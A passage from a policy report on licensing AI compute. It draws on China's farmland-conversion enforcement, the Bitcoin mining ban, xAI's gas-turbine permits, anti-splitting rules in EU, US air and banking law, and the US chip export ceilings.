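| 2005 | 1.8% | 13,805 | 52,193 | 111,723 | 0.47 |
| 2006 | 1.6% | 25,505 | 92,237 | 131,077 | 0.70 |
| 2007 | 11.9% | 26,744 | 99,069 | 123,343 | 0.80 |
| 2008 | 10.8% | 12,906 | 57,660 | 100,266 | 0.58 |
| 2009 | 21.9% | 12,793 | 37,973 | 72,940 | 0.52 |
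| 2010 | 100% | 10,923 | 45,124 | 66,373 | 0.68 |

The 2004 suspension seems to have had at most a brief effect. The illegal area fell by about a third in 2005 but passed its earlier peak in 2006. The much larger fall after 2007 lasted longer and coincided with the inspectorate, wider satellite coverage and the new rules on officials.

Sun points out that a recorded violation requires both an offender and an official willing to record the offence, so a low figure may mean either few offences or little enforcement. The high figures for 2006 and 2007 coincide with national enforcement campaigns, including a "hundred-day action" by the land ministry. The low figure for 2009 falls in the middle of a four-trillion-yuan stimulus programme, when the government deliberately relaxed land enforcement to protect growth. Officials did not deal with many of that period's violations until 2010, which helps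 explain why the total rose again.

### Estimates of the effect of satellites and inspectors

Zhong and colleagues used data on 29 provinces from 1999 to 2010 to test whether illegal conversion fell in a province after inspections covered more of its area, allowing for economic growth, population, income and dependence on land sales. Neither kind of inspection had a clear effect in the same year. In the following year, each additional percentage point of satellite coverage was associated with 2.4 fewer hectares of illegal conversion. The average province had 482 hectares a year, so full coverage would have cut that by about half.

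The estimate for the inspectorate's routine inspections was about 41 hectares per percentage point, about 17 times as large. The team concluded that satellites reduced illegal conversion by about 11% between 2000 and 2010, and that the inspectorate reduced it by about 33% in 2009 and 2010.

Both percentages look too high, even if one accepts the model. The team calculated the farmland saved as a percentage of what offenders still took, when the natural comparison is with what they would have taken without inspections. For satellites, the team also seems to have left out the years in which the model shows no effect. Correcting both problems lowers the satellite figure to 7% or 8%, and correcting the first lowers the inspectorate's figure to about 25%.

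The estimate for the inspectorate has a more serious weakness. It rests on two years of results, and the model does not separately adjust for events that affected the whole country in a given year. The fall attributed to inspectors could therefore have come from the financial crisis or the 2008 rules on officials. The estimate is also suspiciously large. In the most heavily inspected province and year, inspectors covered about 55% of the area. At 41 hectares per percentage point of coverage, they would have prevented the illegal loss of more than 2,200 hectares, over four times what an average province lost illegally in a year.

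Satellites also bias the estimate in the other direction, because they find violations that local officials would have hidden, which raises the recorded total even as offenders become more careful. Their true deterrent effect could therefore be larger than the estimate. The direction of both findings seems believable. The ranking does too, because an inspector who can freeze a city's approvals is a greater threat than a satellite image, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

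The same study found no clear effect from a 2004 reform that stopped city and county governments from appointing local land officials. Changing who appoints the local regulator apparently did much less than sending in an outside regulator.

### Fewer violations, but larger ones?

Chen and colleagues used data from all 31 mainland provinces for 2007 to 2016. They compared the nine provinces that host an inspectorate bureau with the rest, because they expected the threat of inspection to be stronger close to a bureau. Other things being equal, host provinces had about 1,440 fewer cases of illegal land use a year, but the average case was 0.27 hectares larger. They suggest that because each violation carries a risk of being caught, offenders under closer watch break the law less often but take more land each time.

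If this is right, inspections encourage offenders to combine violations because each offence carries its own risk, whereas approval thresholds encourage them to split projects. The total area of illegal land use still seems to fall with inspections. By a rough calculation from the study's averages, a province without a bureau has about 2,250 cases a year of 0.65 hectares each, or 1,460 hectares, while a province with one has about 810 cases of 0.92 hectares each, or 750 hectares.

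However, the evidence for cause and effect is weak. Every province falls under one of the nine bureaus, so the study compares provinces near an inspector's office with provinces further away and cannot show what would have happened without inspectors. It has no data from before the inspectorate. The provinces with offices also include Beijing and Shanghai, which differ from rural provinces in many ways. The national figures fit the theory badly too. The average violation grew from 0.17 to 0.80 hectares between 1999 and 2007, almost entirely before the bureaus existed, and was smaller in each of the next three years.

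Chen and colleagues appear to have misreported one of their main results. They write that a 1% rise in the share of violations formally registered as cases is associated with over 2,100 fewer violations, but the average province had only about 1,830. They coded the share from 0 to 1, so the coefficient measures the difference between registering no violations and registering all of them, and one percentage point corresponds to about 21 fewer violations. Even this smaller association could arise because having fewer violations to handle lets an office register a larger share of them.

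### Enforcement that follows the economy

Sun's study suggests why stronger institutions achieved less than Beijing hoped. To get round the problem of recorded violations, he separated those that officials punished in the year they happened from those they punished later. If a province caught 200 hectares of new violations last year and punishes 300 hectares of older ones this year, the ratio is 1.5. This suggests that officials have become stricter, because they are going back to offences they had missed or tolerated.

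Sun applied this measure to 30 provinces between 1999 and 2013 and found that enforcement weakened when growth slowed. It was also weaker where the provincial governor had once worked alongside a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top leadership. Both effects were modest. When economic growth was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between observations), enforcement tended to be 0.2 standard deviations higher. The effect of political ties was about half that size and less statistically certain.

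The link with growth did not weaken after the inspectorate arrived in 2006, and the estimates suggest it grew stronger. Sun concludes that leaders in Beijing were adjusting enforcement themselves, so moving power from local officials to the centre could not fully solve the problem. He acknowledges that some unmeasured factor might explain the pattern. But the relaxation of 2008 and 2009 was government policy, so his statistics are not the only evidence for the general claim.

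A licensing authority for AI training would face similar pressure. The government that set the limit might want the authority to relax it in a recession, or when a foreign rival seemed to be pulling ahead.

### Did localities keep to their quotas?

Governments regularly approved more conversion than the quotas allowed, even though the quota deduction should have kept overuse in check. In *Can annual land use plan control and regulate construction land growth*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2020) compared approvals with quotas in 31 provinces from 2006 to 2013. They estimated that provinces saved 30,892 hectares in years when they approved less than their quota and added 181,451 hectares, almost six times as much, in years when they approved more. China's construction land grew by 12.43% over the period, compared with 7.65% in the plan.

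Beijing and Shanghai had the best results, and poorer western provinces such as Qinghai and Gansu also did well. Zhou and colleagues attribute the western provinces' results partly to slower growth, which gave them less reason to exceed their quotas. Central and south-western provinces were the most lax. The national government was promoting investment there, in effect asking those provinces to grow quickly on a limited supply of land, and they put growth first.

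Zhou and colleagues call the quotas effective, though not completely successful. That seems generous. Places that approved more construction also built more, but this is unsurprising because approvals lead directly to construction. The provinces together added roughly 4.4 million hectares of construction land in those eight years, about 1.7 million more than planned. The lax years explain only a small part of this excess, since the extra 181,451 hectares come to about a tenth of it. Presumably the rest came from building without approval, or from annual quotas that added up to more than the long-term plan.

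Several practices could soften the deduction. Zhong and colleagues describe a "flexible quota" that the ministry held back and usually gave to provinces near the end of the year. According to Sun, provincial and city officials often travelled to Beijing to negotiate over their violations and got lighter treatment and larger quotas. A city that expects this has little reason to fear losing 200 hectares next year.

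Competition between cities also discouraged restraint. A city that obeys the rules may lose a factory to a neighbour that offers cheap industrial land beyond its quota. To study this kind of interaction, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) compared the land that 262 cities added from 2007 to 2016 with the binding targets in their plans. *Interaction between land financing strategy and the implementation deviation of local governments* (2021) reports that such rivalry contributed to widespread departures from farmland policy. Competition for investment mattered more than competition over land sales, and changing how superiors appraised officials weakened the effect. Unlike a quota penalty, which acts on one city at a time, a change in appraisal can alter what all the cities compete for.

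### When the offender is the state

Images from 2009 showed that roads and railways, which are mostly public works, made up about 57% of the arable land used illegally. Because they are large and easy to see from above, their share of detected violations may be higher than their share of all violations. Still, the figure fits Sun's account of the stimulus years, when many officially designated "key projects" broke land rules.

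The usual penalties are much less effective against public bodies. A fine on a state railway moves money from one public account to another, and a government is unlikely to tear up a new line to restore a strip of farmland. That leaves the threat to officials' careers, but the superiors who decide on an official's promotion often want the motorway built on time.

Many of these projects were probably illegal only because they started before their land approvals arrived. *Land Regulation and Local Service Provision* (2024) describes approvals that took from three months to more than a year, and links the delay to unauthorised building. Where delay is the cause, the central government can improve compliance more by speeding up approvals than by buying better cameras. Faster approvals would not stop a local government from building without permission because it expects a refusal.

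The same difficulty would arise under a compute cap if a ministry or a state-backed company exceeded it. An inspector might easily find the data centre but have no effective penalty to impose.

### Handing approvals to the provinces

While expanding satellite inspection, the central government began to give up some of its power to approve land conversion. In 1999 the ministry had identified 84 cities, including provincial capitals and others with more than 500,000 people, where converting farmland to industrial use needed State Council approval. A pilot in 2011 let provincial governments review individual plots in 35 of these cities. The pilot expanded to 20 more cities in 2012 and to all 84 in 2016. The State Council still approved the total amount of land, so the overall limit remained.

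*Land Regulation and Local Service Provision* compares cities that joined the pilot early with those still waiting, before and after each change. It finds faster growth and less pollution in the pilot cities. It suggests that local governments know their firms better than the central government does and, once free to choose, gave land to more productive businesses and to services. The effect appeared only in cities under heavy financial pressure.

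This is encouraging for delegation as economic policy, but the main results concern growth, pollution and productivity and provide little evidence on whether cities obeyed the land rules. Cities short of money had the strongest reason to convert too much farmland. The ministry decided which cities went first, so those cities may already have been developing differently from the others.

In March 2020 the State Council went further and authorised all provincial governments to approve conversions that had previously needed its own consent, except on permanent basic farmland. In a one-year trial, it let eight provinces and municipalities approve conversions on that farmland too. The size limits for expropriation remained in the law. Where a province decides on a project of any size, a developer gains nothing by splitting it to avoid Beijing, but Beijing no longer looks at the site before work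 begins.

### More monitoring or fewer approvals?

Supporters of tighter control argue that the central government cannot rely on reports from localities that profit from converting land. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend more frequent inspections with full coverage, and perhaps more bureaus. *Land Regulation and Local Service Provision* recommends continuing to decentralise, arguing that distant officials decide slowly and with poor information about individual plots.

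Evidence on pollution partly supports the second view. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Land use supervision and environmental pollution*, found that the inspectorate's bureaus reduced land violations, but that local officials then relaxed environmental enforcement and pollution rose. The effect was strongest where officials had the most to gain from promotion. With less industrial land to offer, they apparently tried to meet their growth targets by regulating existing factories less strictly. Those factories increased their output, while fewer new firms opened. A regulator that tracked only land use would have missed the rise in pollution and judged the inspections a success.

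Satellite data may also affect the judgement of the people who use it. In *Digital Centralization and Autocracy*, Junkai Chen (2025) describes an experiment with more than 2,000 Chinese officials. Some played superiors who gave orders about farmland that appeared to be missing, and a random subset of them received satellite images. In the scenario, the images could mislead because the locality might have replaced a plot that had become unfit for farming with an equivalent field elsewhere. The superiors who received images gave stricter orders. Chen attributes this partly to the state authority behind the satellite programme and partly to overconfidence in the data.

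Other participants played subordinates, who could report the true situation, deceive their superior or carry out a pointless order. Those who knew the superior had satellite data were at first more likely to tell the truth, but they increasingly turned to deception after the superior rejected their explanations.

The experiment's participants were responding to an imagined case with nothing at stake. Chen also registered the design in January 2025, about five months after the experiment ended, so registration does not protect against selective reporting. The mechanism is still plausible, because an image can show that a field has become a building site but not whether the builder had permission or whether the locality has created another field in exchange.

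Since 2020, China's provinces have approved a larger share of land use themselves, while the central government has checked satellite images more often. This seems more sensible than having the State Council read thousands of applications, provided that violations found later carry a real penalty. The main studies of violations don't cover the change because their data end between 2010 and 2016. The system also depends on the regulated activity being visible to satellites, which a compute regulator could not assume.

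## How have other projects, including data centres, avoided higher approval?

The best-documented computing projects that avoided higher approval did so without splitting. Chinese Bitcoin miners hid their machines after a national ban, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, ran dozens of gas turbines without air permits because local regulators classed them as temporary or mobile. Developers have sized data centres just under planning limits, but there seems to be no well-documented case of one proved to have been split to stay under them. Splitting is much better documented for roads, peat bogs, gas wells and bank deposits, and the rules against it in those fields could serve as models for a compute regulator.

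### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

China's ban on Bitcoin mining is probably the closest precedent for a national cap on computing, because the state forbade a type of calculation and then had to find the machines performing it. Bitcoin miners run specialised machines that guess at a mathematical puzzle, and the network pays new coins to whoever guesses right. The hash rate is the number of guesses per second.

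In May 2021 the Chinese authorities stepped up a campaign against cryptocurrencies. By June they had told banks to stop handling crypto transactions and issued bans on mining, according to TRT World's *US eclipses China as global hub for Bitcoin mining* (2021). The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates each country's share of the global hash rate. The last row of the table comes from a different series, published by the mining-data service Hashrate Index.

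| Date | China's estimated share of global mining |
|---|---|
| September 2020 | 75% |
| April 2021 | 46% |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22.3% |
| October 2021 to January 2022 | about 20% |
| Early 2026 (Hashrate Index) | 12% |

Much of the fall came before the ban, since China's share of mining had already dropped by 29 percentage points by April 2021. The reported share of zero was probably never accurate, because Cambridge locates miners by the IP addresses they use to connect to mining pools, the services through which miners combine their work. A miner in Sichuan who connects through a proxy (a relay server) in another country appears to be in that country.

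The centre itself doubted that hidden sites on such a scale could have appeared within a month. TRT World's *China remerges as major bitcoin mining hub despite ban* (2022) reports that the centre thought many miners had probably kept working behind foreign proxies and later felt safe enough to use local ones. If so, the index recovered partly because miners were hiding less carefully.

The ban did stop many machines for a time. Cambridge put the initial fall in global mining at 38%. Miners cannot distort that figure by using proxies, because anyone can estimate the network's total speed from how quickly it solves puzzles. If China had 46% of the original total and the whole fall happened there, Chinese mining dropped to 8% of the original total while global mining dropped to 62%, which would have left China with a share of about 13%. Its share would have been lower still if miners elsewhere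 were expanding at the same time. On these figures, miners who kept running in secret cannot alone account for the 22.3% recorded in September, so some operators had probably switched their machines back on.

Miners who stayed moved to small, scattered sites and used electricity from outside the grid, where no power company would notice the load. Mining can be dispersed this way because each machine works almost independently. AI training needs fast links between chips, so a banned training project may be harder to hide than a mining operation.

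Local governments often welcomed cryptocurrency miners, especially in places with surplus hydropower. The most serious known case is that of Xiao Yi, the Communist Party secretary of Fuzhou, a city in Jiangxi province. He gave a large mining company subsidies and secure electricity, and had city departments disguise its consumption in their statistics. In 2023 a court sentenced him to life imprisonment for bribery and abuse of power, partly because of his support for the company. Electricity data, an obvious way to find hidden computing, were unreliable in Fuzhou because the officials who compiled them worked for the person protecting the company.

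China still mines a lot of Bitcoin. Bitcoinist's *Bitcoin Hash Still Concentrated As Top 3 Nations Control 65%* (2026) cites a Hashrate Index estimate that China has 12% of global mining computation, behind the United States and Russia. It puts the global total at 953 exahashes (billion billion guesses) per second, so China's part would be about 114. In April 2021, just before the ban, China had 46% of roughly 160 exahashes per second, or about 74. By this rough comparison, more mining computation takes place in China now than before the ban. Newer machines make far more guesses with the same electricity, so China may well have fewer machines and use less power. But a regulator that wanted to limit the amount of computation would have failed, even though China's share fell by about three-quarters.

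### xAI's gas turbines

The US Clean Air Act requires a company to get a permit before it builds a large stationary source of pollution, such as a power station. For a mobile engine, such as a lorry's, the manufacturer has the design certified, and the owner does not need a construction permit for each place where the engine runs. A company can therefore save a lot of time if a regulator agrees that its power plant is mobile.

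At Colossus 1, its first data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, xAI ran as many as 35 turbines that the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, said had no permits. The county health department had treated them as temporary equipment, exempt for up to 364 days. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit Against Elon Musk's AI*, the company later removed 20 and obtained permits for the other 15. By then the unpermitted turbines had supplied the power xAI needed to get started.

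For Colossus 2, also in Memphis, xAI put the power plant about a mile away across the state line, in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental agency accepted the plant's turbines as "mobile" and "temporary" because they would stay on their flatbed trailers (The Vanguard USA, *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*, 2026). The NAACP points out that each turbine weighs more than 200,000 pounds (about 90 tonnes) and is 100 feet (30 metres) long.

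Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reports 18 turbines in summer 2025 and 57 by June 2026. By autumn 2026, the state's exemption covered 69 turbines.

### What the federal agency required

The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) contradicted the state's reasoning in January 2026. In a rule (Federal Register, 2026), it stated that a turbine mounted on a trailer can still be stationary, and that it had historically regulated even portable turbines as stationary sources. It also created a category of temporary turbines, which may stay at one location for up to 24 months with lighter testing and record-keeping requirements.

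The agency expected operators to try to stretch the category, so it added three conditions:

- Moving a turbine to another spot within the same facility does not restart the 24 months.
- Replacing it with another temporary turbine does not extend them.
- A turbine that stays longer loses its temporary status for the whole period, so the operator may be in violation from the first day.

The last condition is the most useful for other regulators. Under an ordinary time limit, an operator who overstays is in violation only from the day the limit expires. Under this condition, the operator also risks penalties for the first two years, and the risk grows with every month of operation. But the EPA did not cap the number of temporary turbines at one site. Some commenters had warned about the combined pollution from many turbines, and the agency left that to local permitting authorities.

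When the rule came out, *EPA pokes Musk over using unpermitted turbines for AI* (Wittenberg, 2026) reported that it could complicate xAI's expansion, but the plant kept growing. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* describes thermal drone footage that showed turbines running there nearly two weeks after the rule. Earthjustice represents the NAACP in court, but nobody disputes that the turbines were running, since the state had allowed it.

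The EPA may yet adopt the position it rejected. *'Mobile' Sources For On-Site Generation May Be A Risky Bet* (Collins and Boudreau, 2026) reports that the agency's head of air policy confirmed in March that it was considering treating large data-centre generators as mobile sources. The January rule already leaves room for this change. It will exclude certified portable turbines if the EPA writes emission standards for them, according to the law firm Clark Hill's *EPA's New Turbine Rules Provide Air Permitting Relief for Data Centers* (2026). Data centres could then lawfully do what xAI has done, provided their turbines met those standards.

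### The lawsuit over the Southaven plant

The NAACP sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech in April 2026 under a provision that lets private citizens enforce the Clean Air Act. It asked the court to stop the unpermitted turbines and impose penalties of up to $124,426 per day of violation.

The state and federal governments, either of which might have enforced the law, both opposed the suit. Mississippi's governor wrote to the court to support dismissal. In *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), the Department of Justice argued that the state had decided no permit was necessary, that only federal officials may decide whether to enforce federal law, and that the military depends on xAI's Grok model. In a declaration attached to the motion, a Pentagon official called Grok's continued operation "a matter of paramount national security".

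The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* (2026), identifies a weakness in the Justice Department's argument about enforcement. A government that declines to enforce a duty normally accepts that the duty exists. Here neither the state nor the EPA had required xAI to seek a permit, so the department was asking for the same deference to a decision that no duty existed. If the courts accepted this, a friendly regulator could protect a project from private lawsuits by misreading the law in the project's favour.

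Judge Debra Brown rejected the government's motion on 19 October 2026. She let the Justice Department join the case but held that it could not end a citizen's suit on its own. On 30 October she denied xAI's request to dismiss the case, finding that the turbines were not mobile sources under Mississippi's federally approved air-quality plan. She reasoned that the turbines were very large and did not propel themselves while operating, according to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*. The state agency replied that it was not a party to the case and that the order did not bind it.

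The October rulings did not decide whether xAI must pay penalties or shut down the turbines, and the NAACP's request for an immediate halt was still undecided at the time. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Court Rejects Government’s Power To Dismiss Citizen Suits* (2026) describes both rulings as setting up an appeal. Setty's *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* (2026) reports that on 30 November the federal government asked the court for permission to appeal.

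TecnoAndroid's *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti* (2026) reports that xAI has promised to remove all 69 disputed turbines by July 2027, as it moves to a permanent plant of 1.2 gigawatts. Mississippi approved 41 turbines for that plant in March 2026. The complaint dates the first installations to August 2025, so removal by July 2027 would fall just within the EPA's 24 months. Even if xAI loses, it may no longer need the turbines by the time of a final judgment.

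The possible fines look small for a project of this size. If the court counted one violation a day, the fines for a full year would be about $45 million, compared with the $20 billion investment xAI has announced in Southaven. They would be higher if the court counted several violations a day. The company also started building on about 30 acres before it had the water-pollution permits it needed. It told investors that the fines could reach $6.1 million, or 0.03% of the announced investment. Waiting may well have cost more than the fine, as with the Chinese developers who built first and sought permits later.

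The plant depended on a local workaround, not on hiding its turbines or splitting the project on paper, and for much of 2026 the national government helped to defend it. Only private plaintiffs seriously challenged it. A compute licensing law that only the government could enforce would lack the safeguard of private lawsuits, although private plaintiffs can act only on violations they know about.

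### Planning limits for data centres

Planning rules also have size thresholds. Since 2024 the Netherlands has barred new "hyperscale" data centres from nearly all the country, after a dispute over a very large one Meta had planned in Zeewolde. A data centre counts as hyperscale if its site covers more than 10 hectares and its electrical connection is at least 70 megawatts.

The rule applies only when both conditions hold, so a developer can avoid it without splitting a project. For example, a tall building on 9 hectares could draw 200 megawatts and remain outside the rule. Similarly, if a proposal defines a regulated computing cluster by both its total computing speed and its networking, as US Executive Order 14110 did, an operator who falls short on either measure escapes the whole duty.

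California's Energy Commission must license thermal power plants of 50 megawatts or more. It adds together the capacity of a data centre's backup diesel generators, so a site with dozens of small generators can need a state licence. The commission may exempt a plant of up to 100 megawatts if it finds no substantial environmental harm. Local authorities then handle the permits.

Two of the projects that sought this exemption, Laurelwood in Santa Clara and Great Oaks South in San Jose, had a stated maximum of 99 megawatts. The developers probably chose that number with the limit in mind. This was lawful and open, and the commission still reviewed both projects. Each project's generators had a combined rating above 100 megawatts, but the commission counts the most power the building can use, because some generators are spares and none can supply the grid. A compute regulator would face a similar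 choice between counting installed chips and counting the chips an operator can run at once.

Building in phases is harder to judge. A developer may apply for one hall this year and another in two years to stay under a limit, but it may also do so because power often arrives in stages and tenants sign up one at a time. A series of neighbouring applications therefore does not prove evasion. An internal plan showing that the developer always intended to build the whole site would be much better evidence.

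### Divided projects in EU environmental law

EU law requires an environmental assessment before certain projects go ahead. For many types of project, member states may set size thresholds below which no assessment is needed. Ireland set its threshold at 200 hectares for planting new forest and 50 hectares for extracting peat. The European Commission took Ireland to the EU's Court of Justice and won in 1999 (case C-392/96, *Commission v Ireland*).

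The court objected that the thresholds were based only on size, although a small project in a sensitive place can do serious damage. It also held that Ireland had failed to prevent developers from avoiding assessment by splitting their projects. Under the Irish rules, ten neighbouring peat workings of 49 hectares each could cover 490 hectares without an assessment. The court noted that no peat project in Ireland had ever been assessed, although extraction had become an industrial business.

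The Commission only had to show that projects with serious combined effects could all escape the requirement, not that any developer had split a project on purpose. The case therefore applies to governments as much as to developers, because a member state must design its thresholds so that developers cannot avoid them by splitting projects.

In 2008 the court applied the principle to a single large scheme in case C-142/07, *Ecologistas en Acción*. Madrid had rebuilt its M-30 ring road as a series of separate projects, and an environmental group argued that the city should have assessed them as one. The court ruled that splitting a scheme could not remove the duty to assess works likely to have significant effects together. It told the Spanish court to decide whether the parts belonged together by looking in particular at how close and how similar they were, and how they interacted.

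A test like this is hard to avoid through paperwork, because splitting a road into several contracts does not change the road. But developers cannot calculate in advance how much similarity is too much, and courts may take years to decide. Drivers were already using the new Madrid tunnels when the judgment arrived. The duty is also only to assess, so an authority that has studied the combined effects may still approve the project.

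### Adding up sources in US air permits

American air-permit law uses more definite tests. It treats pollution sources as one facility only if they belong to the same broad industrial group, stand on contiguous or adjacent land, and have the same owner or are otherwise under common control.

The Southaven plant shows why it matters whether the turbines' emissions are added together. According to the complaint, 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, or 63 tons each. A plant of this type generally needs the strictest kind of construction permit if it can emit 250 tons a year. One turbine would be far below that limit, but four would pass it. Dividing the turbines among subsidiaries wouldn't have helped xAI, because a parent company controls its subsidiaries. Arguing that the turbines were mobile would have helped much more, because if the argument succeeded, none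 of them would count toward the limit.

Each condition also gives operators a way to keep their sites from being counted together. In *Summit Petroleum v. EPA* (2012), a company had a gas-processing plant in Michigan and about 100 wells spread over some 43 square miles. The EPA counted them together because they worked as a single system connected by pipelines. A federal appeals court disagreed, holding that "adjacent" refers to physical distance, so the agency could not treat distant sites as adjacent just because they depended on one another.

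A rule based on adjacent land would leave a serious gap for compute, because it would treat two data centres hundreds of miles apart as unrelated even though they could work on the same model. The requirement of common control also has a weakness. Since 2018, the EPA has interpreted control as the power to make decisions that affect compliance with air-pollution rules. Under that reading, a company that runs its own power plant beside its customer's factory will often count as a separate source, even if it sells nearly all its output to that customer.

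The EPA has a related rule for facilities that expand in steps. It combines changes that are substantially related, technically or economically, and presumes that changes three or more years apart are separate, though either side can rebut this with evidence. Three years is a reasonable period for factories, and a patient owner might wait that long. A similar gap between AI training runs would span several generations of models, so a developer would lose more from the delay than it could gain by staying below the threshold.

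### When splitting itself is a crime

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury. If a bank knows that several transactions in one business day are by or for the same person, it must add them together. This aggregation rule has limits, since a customer can use several banks or come back the next day.

Congress therefore made the splitting itself a crime. Section 5324 of title 31 of the US Code prohibits structuring a transaction, or helping someone structure one, to evade the report. The offence applies even if the money is legal and each deposit is below $10,000. Prosecutors must prove why the person divided the money, but they do not need to show that the parts add up to a particular total within a fixed period. The maximum sentence is normally five years in prison, and ten in aggravated cases.

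Proving why someone split a transaction can be difficult. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 and went from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each, plainly to avoid the reports that banks file on larger cash transactions. In 1994 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the government had not proved he knew that structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement within months, but prosecutors must still show that the defendant meant to evade the reports.

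The offence also caught people who had little to hide. A shopkeeper may keep deposits under $10,000 because an insurance policy covers only that much cash, or because a bank clerk complained about the forms. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of seizures for structuring and found that about nine in ten involved legally earned money. In 2019 Congress restricted the tax authority's power to seize money for structuring alone.

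There are far fewer AI developers than bank customers, and the developers have lawyers, so innocent mistakes of this kind would be rarer. But their motives would be harder to prove, because a developer can nearly always give a technical reason for training a model in stages. The rule would probably work best against people who discuss the threshold in writing and those who help them, such as a cloud provider that suggests dividing an order. Few prosecutions might be needed if the threat of one made employees unwilling to take part.

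### How often do projects stop just below a threshold?

Successful evasion doesn't lead to court cases, so economists look for it in the distribution of project sizes. If nobody is manipulating sizes, there should be about as many projects just below a threshold as just above it. An unusually large number just below, which economists call bunching, suggests that people are adjusting their projects to stay under the threshold.

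*Bunching Below Thresholds to Manipulate Public Procurement* (Tas, 2023) applied this idea to public contracts in Europe. Public bodies must follow EU procurement rules for contracts above certain values, including advertising them across the Union. Tas tested individual public bodies for a jump in the number of contracts at the threshold, using the costs officials had estimated beforehand. Between 10% and 13% of the bodies examined had a high probability of bunching contracts below the threshold.

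Testing each body separately is a good choice, because a national average might hide a few persistent offenders. But the result doesn't show how the bodies stayed below the limit. An official could split a purchase, record a low estimate or buy less, and buying less is usually lawful.

The method would be of little use for training runs at first, because it needs many observations close to the threshold and too few models have reached even the EU's threshold so far. A regulator could apply it sooner to cloud rentals or chip orders, which are far more numerous. Even then, inspectors could use a pile-up only to decide where to look.

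### The four questions behind anti-splitting rules

All these rules have to settle who controls the parts, how the parts depend on one another, how close they are in time and place, and whether anyone intended to avoid the threshold. The answers differ considerably:

| Rule | Control | Dependence | Time and place | Intent needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU environmental assessment | Separate developers' projects can count together | Similarity and interaction matter | Geographical closeness matters, with no fixed distance | No |
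| US air permits | Common control required | Same industrial group; later changes must be substantially related | Adjacent land; changes three years apart presumed separate | No |
| EPA's temporary turbines | Not part of the test | A replacement turbine does not extend the limit | One location, 24 months | No |
| US cash reports by banks | By or for the same person | Not part of the test | One business day | No |
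| US offence of structuring | Includes anyone who helps | Parts of a plan to evade the report | No fixed period or place | Yes |

Control is the easiest of these to check, because company registers and contracts record much of it, but it is also easy to rearrange. Companies with no common owner can still agree to build one project together, and a rule that covers only common ownership would miss them. Dependence is closer to what a regulator wants to know. For example, a stretch of tunnel is of little use without the rest of the road, however many firms build it. But judging dependence takes technical knowledge and access to the plans.

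Fixed limits on time and distance give businesses certainty but also make evasion easier to plan. The EPA reduced this problem for temporary turbines by backdating the penalty for overstaying to the first day. A regulator could treat a series of projects similarly, so that if a later part brought the total above the threshold, the earlier parts would lose their exemption too. That would be harsh on a developer whose plans had honestly changed, so the law would need to let developers declare the change and apply for approval before starting the later part.

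An objective test should decide whether the parts of a project need approval together. If a licence were required only when prosecutors could prove a plan to evade, the regulator would usually not learn that one had been needed until the work was finished. Intent matters most for punishment, so the criminal offence should apply only to people who split a project to avoid approval.

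## What has happened where governments license AI chips by quantity?

In January 2025 the United States capped AI chip exports to most countries, but it dropped the cap four months later without having enforced it. A narrower rule took effect in November 2026, too recently to show results. Controls on chip exports to China stayed in force throughout, but Chinese buyers got round them by smuggling chips and renting them in neighbouring countries. Despite these problems, American export licensing is the closest working example of a central authority approving a limited quantity of compute.

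### Licensing a shipment and licensing a training run

A company that wants to send advanced chips to a restricted destination applies to the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which considers who will receive them, where, and how many. BIS does not ask to see a training plan. Once the chips have arrived, their owner can usually run them for as long as it likes. An American developer can buy any number of chips for a data centre at home without applying.

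Export licensing has some advantages over a domestic training licence. Exported chips cross a border, where customs authorities record them, and only a few companies sell the most advanced ones. The seller applies for the licence, so BIS does not depend entirely on what the developer tells it. US law also covers many chips made abroad with American technology.

The main disadvantage is that the United States has little authority where the chips end up. China's central government could dismiss a mayor who tolerated illegal building, but the United States cannot dismiss another country's trade minister who wants more data centres, so it has to rely on threats. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions.

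### The country ceilings of January 2025

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the Diffusion Rule, required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country and treated three groups of countries differently. Companies from 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, generally needed no individual licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. BIS would continue to refuse nearly all applications for exports to Macau and to countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran. Every other country, including India and Poland, had a ceiling on the quantity of chips it could receive.

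The rule set that ceiling at 790,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP) for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. BIS would normally approve licences until a country reached its ceiling and refuse them afterwards. TPP measures a chip's speed, adjusted for the length of the numbers it works with:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, this is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The result is the same for 8-bit numbers, because the chip's higher speed cancels out their shorter length. The table converts the main limits into H100s and includes the threshold BIS adopted in November 2026 for comparison.

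| Limit | TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Most countries, total for 2025–2027 | 790,000,000 | about 50,000 |
| The same, if the government gave security assurances | 1,580,000,000 | about 100,000 |
| One approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | about 40,000 |
| The same company in 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | about 320,000 |
| One buyer using the small-order exemption, per year | 26,900,000 | about 1,700 |
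| Remote access for Chinese companies (November 2026 rule) | 12,000,000 | about 760 |

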